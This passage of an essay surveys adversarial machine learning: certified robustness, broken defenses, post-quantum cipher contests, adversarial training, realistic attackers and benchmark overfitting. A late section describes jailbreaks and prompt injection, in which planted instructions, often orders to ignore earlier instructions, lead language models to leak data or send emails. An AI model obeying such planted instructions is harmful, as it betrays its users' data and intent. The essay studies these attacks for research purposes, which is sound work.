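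Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly and with such a proof. *LiST* (2026) pairs this lower bound on robust accuracy with the upper bound from attacks. Certificates are the one route that fully meets the standard, but they don't yet reach very far. Hu and colleagues report these results for their largest models, including two versions with two billion parameters for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

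| Pictures | Certified radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with artificial extra training data | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with artificial extra training data | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

We can't compare these figures directly with the earlier ones for ε = 8/255, because Hu and colleagues measure straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it about 1.74, which is twelve times the smaller CIFAR-10 radius in the table and four times the larger one. A radius of 2 would cover every change allowed at ε = 8/255. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 12.5%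 on CIFAR-10 at that radius, down from 44.3% at a radius of 0.75.

Interval methods work with the max-norm directly, so they need no such conversion, but they have other drawbacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that training a network for certification often lowers its ordinary accuracy. Networks trained on adversarial examples tend to do better under attack but are hard to certify. The lower bound is therefore little help for many of the models with the best scores under attack.

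Network size is a further obstacle, because checking a network exactly is NP-hard and the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), some exact methods reach their limit at a few thousand units. The paper finds a large gap between the networks that researchers can fully verify and those in use, except in fields such as avionics, where engineers deliberately keep networks small. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that provable guarantees do not yet exist for most defenses of language models, but predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

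A finished proof may not quite match the program that runs, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier rounds of the contest allowed a small numerical tolerance, so the organizers could in principle have accepted both a proof that a property held and a counterexample to it. They tightened the rules in 2026, but concede that the most borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

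Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, object to the way researchers present certificates. A certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same when the input changes by less than a chosen distance, but that answer may be wrong. A model that gives every picture the same label would receive a certificate for all of them. Researchers avoid this problem by counting only correct answers, but people who use a model don't have the correct labels. A picture that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, and the guarantee may not cover rotations or other changes outside the chosen distance. Cullen and colleagues grant that partial protection is an improvement, but they think talk of guarantees is likely to produce "security theater".

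### Universal claims in other sciences

A skeptic might answer that every science makes universal claims from samples. Chemists have melted only a tiny share of the world's copper, yet they give one melting point for all of it without being asked for a proof.

Chemists can generalize from the copper they test because it resembles the copper that other people will use. Security claims are different because an attacker chooses inputs after reading the paper. The digit detectors of 2017 did very well on fresh examples, and those examples were a sound sample. But once Carlini and Wagner had studied the detectors, they no longer had any reason to choose similar examples.

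This reply holds only if there is an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give two other reasons to study robustness: to learn how badly a system could fail in an unpredictable environment, and to compare machines with people. They want researchers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary in these cases too. For chance failures, that seems stricter than necessary. If a system meets a bad input once in a million uses, it will fail about that often, and engineers can estimate the rate by sampling and decide whether it is acceptable. Surviving a determined attacker would be strong evidence that a system is safe from chance failures, but we can learn little from a successful attack about how often failures would happen by chance.

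The skeptic can also point to cryptography. Widely used forms of encryption rely on unproved assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. The main reason to believe factoring is hard is that experts have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one. Security specialists therefore also draw general conclusions from failed searches, provided the searchers were capable, knew the design and wanted to succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues judged in 2022 that training on adversarial examples, with its variants, was the only general-purpose defense without a proof that had withstood such scrutiny.

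## The view that breaking defenses is how the field corrects itself

A record of failed attacks like the one for factoring builds up only if people keep attacking in public, and they will break most of what they attack along the way. On the third view, the list of broken defenses is the early part of such a record. Someone publishes a claim, someone else downloads the code and finds the weakness, and everyone learns not to rely on that defense. If nobody checked, there would be no breaks to count, so a long list is at least evidence that people are checking.

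Carlini made a version of this case in his 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*. He listed defenses from six conferences between 2016 and 2018, nearly all of them broken, and asked whether the field had made any progress. He proposed measuring progress by how much researchers learn, even if they gain little robustness, and he could name a lesson for most of the early breaks. Researchers learned about gradient masking from the 2016 defenses. In 2017 they learned how much an attack depends on the quantity it tries to maximize, and that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. He put only question marks for 2019 and admitted that the field had learned less than he had hoped.

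He also said that errors in evaluating a defense are acceptable but errors in evaluating an attack are not. This makes sense if attacks are how the field corrects itself, because a bad attack could discredit a good defense. But researchers can correct attacks too, as happened when Fort found the bug in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

### Frictionless reproducibility

The general argument that easy checking drives progress comes from the statistician David Donoho. His *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) describes a state he calls frictionless reproducibility, in which a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, and then modify it. He thinks it has three components: public data, shared code that lets other people rerun the complete workflow exactly, and challenges, which are competitions on a shared dataset with a fixed numerical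 score and a public leaderboard.

Donoho thinks that progress is notably slower when any one of shared data, shared code or a scored challenge is missing. The Netflix prize of 2009 had data and a score, but the teams didn't generally share code. Clinical researchers can often share methods and tasks but not patient records. When scientists share data and code without a challenge, there is no single number for a crowd to improve. Donoho says that empirical machine learning has gone furthest in adopting all three, and he attributes its speed more to this than to deep learning itself. He supports this with examples and almost fifty years of experience, but he doesn't measure rates of progress across fields, so the causal claim is an informed opinion.

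A defense paper with released code gives other researchers both the code and the data, since CIFAR-10 is public. However, the many failed reproductions by Carlini, Rando and colleagues show how difficult released code can still be to use.

The challenge is harder to supply. Donoho wants a score that anyone can reproduce, and accuracy under AutoAttack qualifies, but robust accuracy doesn't because nobody can compute it. Developers who compete on a leaderboard may therefore be raising the wrong number. Attackers are in a better position. The paper gives them a threat model and a claimed accuracy to beat, and anyone can verify a permitted adversarial example once someone has found it. So released code gives the breaker nearly everything on Donoho's list, while the builder still lacks a trustworthy score. (Donoho himself warns that competitions don't inevitably produce lasting knowledge, since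 a winner may owe a narrow victory to random tweaks. He relies on critical review by the community to sort this out.)

Checking a defense can take very little work. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini played a recording of himself breaking a defense from a top security conference, using its authors' own notebook. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures. The authors' attack was supposed to lower this figure, but when he ran it, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested. He then changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. He said he could tell within two days whether any defense against adversarial pictures worked.

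### Contests in which most designs fall

Cryptographers have made this kind of checking a formal process. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public contest for a new standard cipher. It accepted fifteen designs in 1998, cut them to five in 1999, chose one in 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Anyone, including the entrants, could attack the candidates throughout the contest.

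NIST began a similar process in December 2016 for encryption and signatures that could withstand quantum computers. It received 69 proposals, according to the trade outlet Inside Quantum Technology, and seven became finalists. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, explain that every team had to summarize the known attacks on its design and estimate what they would cost. In 2022 other researchers broke two of the surviving candidates:

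| | Rainbow (signatures) | SIKE (agreeing on a key) |
|---|---|---|
| Design dates from | 2005 | 2011 |
| Stage reached | Finalist | Fourth round |
| Attack published | February 2022 | July 30, 2022 |
| Time to break the lowest security level | 53 hours on a laptop, on average | 62 minutes on one processor core |
| Highest security level | Still impractical to break | 20 hours 37 minutes |
| Outcome | Not selected | Eliminated |

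In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens broke a version of Rainbow whose public key is a system of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns. The secret key includes a hidden family of solutions. Beullens picked a random vector and derived extra linear equations from it. About one time in fifteen, one of the hidden solutions also satisfies these extra equations, which reduce the problem to 31 unknowns. Each try took 3 hours and 32 minutes, so the attack took 53 hours on average. Rainbow's designers had already enlarged this version slightly for the final round, and Beullens estimated that breaking the larger one would take about 256 times as much work, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop.

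In SIKE, each party takes a secret path from one elliptic curve to another and publishes the end of the path, along with the images of some agreed points. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru used those images and a theorem from 1997 to test guesses about the path one stretch at a time, so an attacker can recover the key digit by digit instead of guessing it all at once. Castryck and Decru released their code, and the security firm NCC Group soon published its own version, described in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*.

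Neither scheme had become a standard. In July 2022 NIST chose four other designs, and IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* attributes Rainbow's absence from that group to the attack. SIKE advanced to the fourth round that month and was broken less than four weeks later. Its designers acknowledged that it was insecure and advised people not to use it. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024.

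In both cases, cryptographers kept what was sound. Rainbow added a layer to Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, an older scheme that, with well-chosen parameters, has withstood attack since 1999. It is one of the candidates in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). The SIKE attack needs the points that SIKE publishes, and Alagic and colleagues note that many related schemes don't publish any.

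Surviving attacks is also not enough for a candidate to be selected. Nobody had broken BIKE as SIKE was broken, but in March 2025 NIST passed it over for a rival, HQC, whose security analysis it considered more mature and stable. NIST staff openly ask for attacks, and Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, also invited people to look for errors in the candidates' specifications and security proofs. A flaw in the argument is therefore worth reporting even without a working attack, much as Zimmermann and colleagues want for defenses.

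The newest case also shows the limits of those proofs. HAWK, another of the nine candidates, had survived two rounds. Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reports that an AI model from Anthropic helped find an attack that took HAWK out of the contest in July. HAWK came with a proof that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a certain mathematical puzzle. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack*, the proof is correct, but the designers had overestimated how hard the puzzle was. Their estimate, like the one for factoring, was based on the failure of earlier attacks.

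### Six years of AES, six years of defenses

In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini argued that defenses were not improving as ciphers had. He showed that computer-generated pictures had improved enormously between 2014 and 2022, while demonstrations of adversarial examples from 2013 and 2022 looked much the same. He acknowledged that defenses are hard to build, but said that ciphers are too, and that less than six years of work on AES had produced something "basically perfect". His own field was still publishing defenses "that are broken by undergrads" after more than six years.

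The undergraduates' results complicate both sides' arguments. The optimists praise easy checking, and if a student can refute a paper from a major conference, checking is easy. But the researchers who proposed the defense could have run the same attack just as easily before they submitted the paper. Everybody knows that a contest entry is provisional, whereas a conference paper presents a defense as a result, and the defense doesn't have to survive a later round.

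It also matters whether a break uses a new idea. Attackers broke Rainbow and SIKE with ideas that nobody had applied to them before, in SIKE's case after eleven years. In another talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini described an early period in which each new defense required a new attack, followed by one in which attackers could reuse old attacks. The thirteen defenses that he, Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 belong to the later period. He quoted a reviewer who complained that the work was not technically novel because it used only known techniques. Carlini answered that the problem is methodological. If so, the breaks corrected those thirteen papers, but researchers learned little from them about how to build a better defense.

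Carlini did see progress in the field, and said that researchers had become very good at evaluating defenses correctly, if they try hard. The result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, where he compared six years of work on training robust networks with a single diffusion model, a type of model that generates pictures by removing noise. Some of the best news therefore came from research on generating pictures rather than from the cycle of defenses and breaks.

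### How much a design can lose before it counts as broken

Carlini has also given reasons why the comparison with cryptography in the 1990s may flatter machine learning. One concerns security margins, for which he credits a 2018 keynote by the computer scientist David Evans, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Counts as broken at |
|---|---|---|
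| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| System security | $2^{-32}$, or 1 in 4.3 billion | $2^{-20}$, or about 1 in a million |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$, or one half | $2^{0}$, or certainty |

Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attacker's chance of success doubles from about $3\times10^{-39}$ to $6\times10^{-39}$, even though no user would notice the change. In machine learning, a defense only has to stop half of the attacks to count as a success.

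The rows don't measure quite the same thing. An earlier version of the table, in Evans (2017), *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, labels the column as the chance that random guessing succeeds, but the figure for a classifier is closer to the share of pictures that a deliberate attack can change. Still, the comparison shows a real advantage for cryptographers, who can see a design weaken long before anyone can exploit it. Researchers found that certain weak keys would make BIKE fail to decrypt at an average rate of at least $2^{-117}$. Nobody will ever see such a failure by chance, but the rate was high enough to defeat the formal security claim for BIKE's lowest level, and its designers changed the decoder. Cryptographers also had some warning about Rainbow. During the third round, an earlier attack by Beullens had cut the estimated cost of breaking its lowest level by a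 factor of about a million, though the Rainbow team argued that the scheme still met NIST's requirements.

Defenses give no such warning, because their reported accuracy under attack is low even before they are broken. Ensemble Everything Everywhere misclassified 38% of CIFAR-10 images under the attack its inventors chose.

Carlini suggested that adversarial machine learning resembles cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave the subject a mathematical basis in the 1940s. If so, it is understandable that the field has no defense comparable to AES, but more rounds of breaking may not produce one until somebody finds better definitions.

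### Adversarial training as the design that lasted

For the optimistic view to be right, breaks have to accumulate into designs that last. The best example is adversarial training, in the form that Madry and co-workers presented at ICLR in 2018. It trains the model on the attacker's pictures. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, training aims at

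$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The inner maximum is a gradient attack that searches, for each training picture, for the permitted change that most increases the current model's loss. If the change makes the model classify a handwritten 7 as a 3, the altered picture goes into training with its correct label, 7. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those altered pictures. The two steps repeat many thousands of times, with each new attack aimed at the updated model.

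Attackers' work can directly help defenders through adversarial training, since a better attack can also supply better training examples. The method has held up. The two defenses that Athalye and colleagues failed to break in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training, and Carlini names it as one of two ideas that survived, along with certified defenses. Adversarial training didn't come from the breaks, but they eliminated dozens of rivals that had looked at least as good on paper. Without the breaks, nobody would have known which defense to build on.

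Progress on adversarial training since then has been less impressive. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini plotted the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack over time. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line up to 2020, then leveled off. Had the trend continued, it would have reached something like 90% by the time of his talk, about four years later. He put the total effort at more than nine thousand papers. A cipher that resisted attack on only this share of inputs would not have got through the first round. Adversarial training has lasted in the sense that its modest claims survive scrutiny.

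The mechanism also depends on checks being easy to do, and they are becoming harder. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress was slow even on toy problems such as small changes to pictures, and that language models make progress harder because the problems are less clearly defined. Carlini said in his talk that he didn't think anyone could do for a language model defense what he could do for an image defense in two days. Nasr and colleagues have since broken all twelve language model defenses they tried, so defenders still have little to build on.

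## The view that both defenses and breaks measure the wrong thing

People who hold the first three views disagree about why defenses fail, but they all assume it matters whether a classifier withstands changes of 8/255. Those who hold the fourth view think it hardly matters, because nobody has shown that real attackers work under such a limit. Whether a defense holds or is broken may therefore make no difference to anyone's safety.

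### Attackers with no need for small changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make changes that no human could notice. They sorted attackers by what limits them and tried to find a convincing case of each kind.

| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
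| Keep the input indistinguishable from a given original | None found |
| Keep the content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Getting a banned person past a face recognition camera and human guards |
| Deliver some kind of payload | Spam, malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

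They granted that many attackers would benefit from being subtle, for instance because it would take longer to catch them. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one, or start from a different picture.

Defense papers often mention a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that someone who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

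Even if an attacker did need to make changes that people wouldn't notice, ε would be a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard for a person to see, but it can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255.

They also ran a small experiment on a version of adversarial training for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated limit. They changed only background pixels, so that the digit stayed legible, and accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, repeating this until the model got it wrong. This took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the model. Both attacks went far beyond the defense's limit, so its claim was still true, but the defense would have been little use against someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter.

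The small-change problem began as a deliberate simplification. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. The solutions mostly didn't. (Goodfellow is also an author of the critique.)

### Attackers who guess

The argument so far is about what a sensible attacker would do. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. According to the slides for their 2023 talk, they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results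 for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 9,000 pages were the ones close to the detector's boundary between phishing and harmless. A skilled attacker with access to gradients could have pushed a page well past that boundary. The detector would then have confidently classified it as harmless, and it would not have been among the 9,000. Incident databases likewise contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty in their slides, where they conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

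Accounts from industry give good reasons to expect simpler attacks. Facebook's spam defense has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and a spammer has to get past all of them without prompt feedback about what worked. The head of AI at the security firm Sophos said that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognizable mark on them, not finding an adversarial example.

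Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, which leaves out the attackers' time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks.

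*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. It argues that gradient attacks are impractical there because outsiders can't see the model or query it freely. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and co-workers for the claim that no known intruder has used gradients, so it adds little independent evidence.

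Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defense has some value even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This contradicts the second view, that there is no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Much depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves last. Gilmer and colleagues point out that spam filtering is a repeated game. Filter operators can collect this week's spam and retrain, so a filter that would fail against a determined expert can still be useful for a while. The inventors of a defense can't use this argument if they have claimed that the defense withstands every change within ε.

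### The price in ordinary accuracy

Protection against an unlikely attacker would be harmless if it were free. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured what it costs. He took all 186 defended models from a public leaderboard, RobustBench, and compared their accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of undefended ("vanilla") models:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{defended}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{undefended}} .$$

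The answer depends on which undefended model the defended ones are compared with. The best published one may have a better design than the defended models, so Bunzel also looked up scores for undefended networks with the same architecture as the defended ones. For 94 models he had to substitute a related architecture, and the last column below leaves those models out.

| Pictures and limit | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to same architecture |
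|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

All figures are averages, and the gaps are in percentage points. The last column gives the fairest comparison, but in two of the rows it covers only nine or ten models, and the undefended scores come from different papers with different training recipes. The newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024. Still, the average gap is negative in every row, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% accuracy, 5.9 points below the best undefended model.

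Lost accuracy is itself a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. The average defended CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about one picture in eight, while an undefended network of a typical matching design misclassifies one in 25. Each picture the attacker submits is therefore about three times as likely to succeed against the defended model.

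Goodfellow dissented from his co-authors here. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that developers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often they expect attacks. Suppose a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers who use the stated threat model. If a defense costs $c$ points on ordinary inputs and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy only when

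$$p > \frac{c}{c+b} .$$

One defense that Goodfellow had helped to develop was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. If we assume that an undefended model gets nothing right under attack, the same calculation with Bunzel's averages gives a break-even share of about 13% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 30% for CIFAR-100. Both figures are probably too low, because accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound and $b$ may be smaller than it appears. They also treat all errors as equally serious, which would be wrong for a system where one successful attack is a disaster. But if attackers of this kind are as rare as Apruzzese and colleagues suspect, few businesses would want to give up accuracy on ordinary inputs for accuracy under attack.

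### Language models and attackers without limits

Language models have changed part of this situation, because attackers can write whatever they like. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce harmful content. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model leak data or send emails.

Attackers don't need gradients to break language models. Rando and colleagues report that most prompt injections are handwritten orders to ignore earlier instructions, that these often work, and that human experts still find stronger jailbreaks than automated search does. An ordinary troublemaker could therefore try the kind of attack that works best for researchers. Developers evidently expect such people, since they keep patching deployed models as new attacks come out. Attackers clearly have an opportunity, but Rando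 and colleagues draw on research papers and do not count attacks by criminals, so their work doesn't show how much harm attackers do.

These more realistic problems are also much harder to study. Everyone could agree on what counted as success with pictures, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer from a language model, and no obvious rule for which prompts count as attacks. For example, a model asked to repeat a harmful sentence will often do so, but this reveals nothing new. In some threat models, the attacker may even retrain the model.

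Finding the worst case is also harder for text than for images. Text is made of discrete tokens, so gradients help much less, and Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as close to random search. As a result, defenders can train only on attacks they already know, which makes adversarial training much less effective.

The scoring is also less reliable. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these setups count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. Also, when a company changes its model without saying so, researchers can no longer repeat earlier tests.

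In the 2026 version of their paper, retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they consider the reply that the field is finally working on real security instead of toys. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a real system is worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, however, they recommend narrow problems that researchers can define formally, such as small changes to pictures. So they value the toy problem partly for the simplicity that Gilmer and colleagues criticize. Prompt injection may be the best compromise, because a test can check directly whether the model sent the email the attacker wanted, although simulated offices and inboxes still differ noticeably from real ones.

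### Failures that are out of date

Reports of failure can mislead too. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers in language processing often made current systems look worse than they were. His main example is a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to a reading test. The F1 scores below, which measure overlap with the correct answer, are for the original test and two versions with distractors.

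| Model | Original test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base, 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base, 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Error rates had roughly halved in two years, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning in general. Bowman also looked at ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

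His second complaint concerns test sets made only of questions that some model got wrong. That model scores zero on them however good it is. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because researchers pick the pictures before attacking them, and the average includes the ones the model still classifies correctly. A list of defenses that someone chose to attack lacks these safeguards.

Bowman's warning also applies to the fourth view. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could find no attacker who needed invisible changes, and the phishing pages date from 2022, so neither finding shows what attackers do now.

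### False claims about unlikely attackers

The fourth view explains why a break can matter to researchers but affect no one else, but it doesn't make the broken claim true. The published score for Ensemble Everything Everywhere overstates its robust accuracy whether or not real attackers stay within the ε bound. Gilmer and colleagues don't dispute this. They count 18 defenses that later work had shown to be weaker than reported, and they call it "disquieting" that a field relies so heavily on a number that so often turns out to be false. Robust accuracy also matters to researchers who aren't concerned with attackers. Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy, because small changes to the input can reduce a model with superhuman scores to guessing.

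The fourth view questions external validity, a common concern in psychology about whether a result holds outside the conditions tested. For example, an experiment might find that a weekly reminder leads students to save more money. Other teams could replicate the result with new students, but the reminder might still fail with retired people. Similarly, the defense for handwritten digits held up within its limit but failed against a line drawn across the picture. Ensemble Everything Everywhere had a worse problem because it failed even within its own limit, as if the reminder had stopped working on students.

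The analogy breaks down in one respect. A reminder that fails with students might still work with retired people. But suppose a real attacker can make every change that the threat model allows, and others besides. Then any picture that is fragile under the threat model is also fragile for that attacker, and

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{real}} \le \mathrm{RA}_{\epsilon} .$$

A break therefore carries over to more realistic conditions better than a successful defense does. Rando and colleagues make a related point when they call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. However, the inequality concerns only whether a harmful change exists, and someone who can't see the model may never find it.

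A break can also change whether a defense is worth using. Ensemble Everything Everywhere classified 88.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about seven points less than a typical undefended network in Bunzel's comparison. If its accuracy under attack were 61.8%, as originally reported, it would be worth using when attackers sent more than about 10% of the pictures. At the corrected accuracy of 10.9%, they would have to send more than about 39%. If hardly any attackers alter pictures this way, the defense isn't worth using at either accuracy.

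## Do defenses overfit attack suites as models overfit benchmarks?

Benchmark overfitting might explain how a weak defense can do well on AutoAttack, which researchers have used to score defenses since 2020. When researchers reuse one test for years, they keep only the changes that raise the score, so part of each gain should come from quirks of those particular test questions and disappear on new ones. But ordinary test sets have remained surprisingly reliable despite heavy reuse, which weakens the case for this explanation.

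### Test sets that survived

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they took images uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and paid crowd workers to check them. For CIFAR-10, they returned to the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers did the labeling that students had done the first time. They then tested a decade of published models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

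Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was worth roughly five years of progress. This looks like overfitting, but there are other possible causes. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on a test set and $P$ its accuracy over all the pictures that the same procedure could have produced. Then

$$A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{old}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{(P_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{new}})}_{\text{different pictures}}+\underbrace{(P_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling luck}} .$$

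Luck accounts for about one point either way. To separate overfitting from a difference in the pictures, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Developers of newer models had more chances to tune them to the old test set, so if overfitting were the cause, the newer models should have lost more. They lost less. On CIFAR-10, the results follow the line

$$A_{\text{new}} \approx 1.69\,A_{\text{old}} - 72.7 ,$$

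with accuracies in percent. A model that scored 90% on the old test gets about 79% on the new one, and a model that scored 95% gets about 88%. Five points of progress on the old pictures therefore became more than eight on the new ones. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11, and the ranking of the models hardly changed on either dataset. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier study by the same team, had found a similar pattern. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they picked only the easiest candidates for a new ImageNet test, the models scored almost exactly what they had scored originally.

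Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. It splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. The split is usually random, so neither part is harder than the other. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little or no overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point. Most exceptions had an obvious cause. One competition had only 100 private test examples, and another, on brain recordings, split the data by subject instead of at random.

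Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argued that so much reuse did so little harm because most models make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of the pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. A new model that errs on much the same pictures as its predecessors is unlikely to outscore them by luck.

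Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote all of these studies, so the studies aren't fully independent. But Mania and colleagues also cite Yadav and Bottou, who built a new test set of handwritten digits and saw no overfitting either.

### Newer benchmarks have done worse

Moritz Hardt, another author of the Kaggle study, has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he explains that statisticians would have locked the test sets in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and that it worked anyway. The ranking of models held up, although their accuracies changed from one dataset to the next, even when the datasets were similar.

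Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), thinks language models have put even the rankings in doubt. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so testers don't know what was in the training data. Benchmarks now often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order of the models at the top. The best models are also becoming too good for people to grade.

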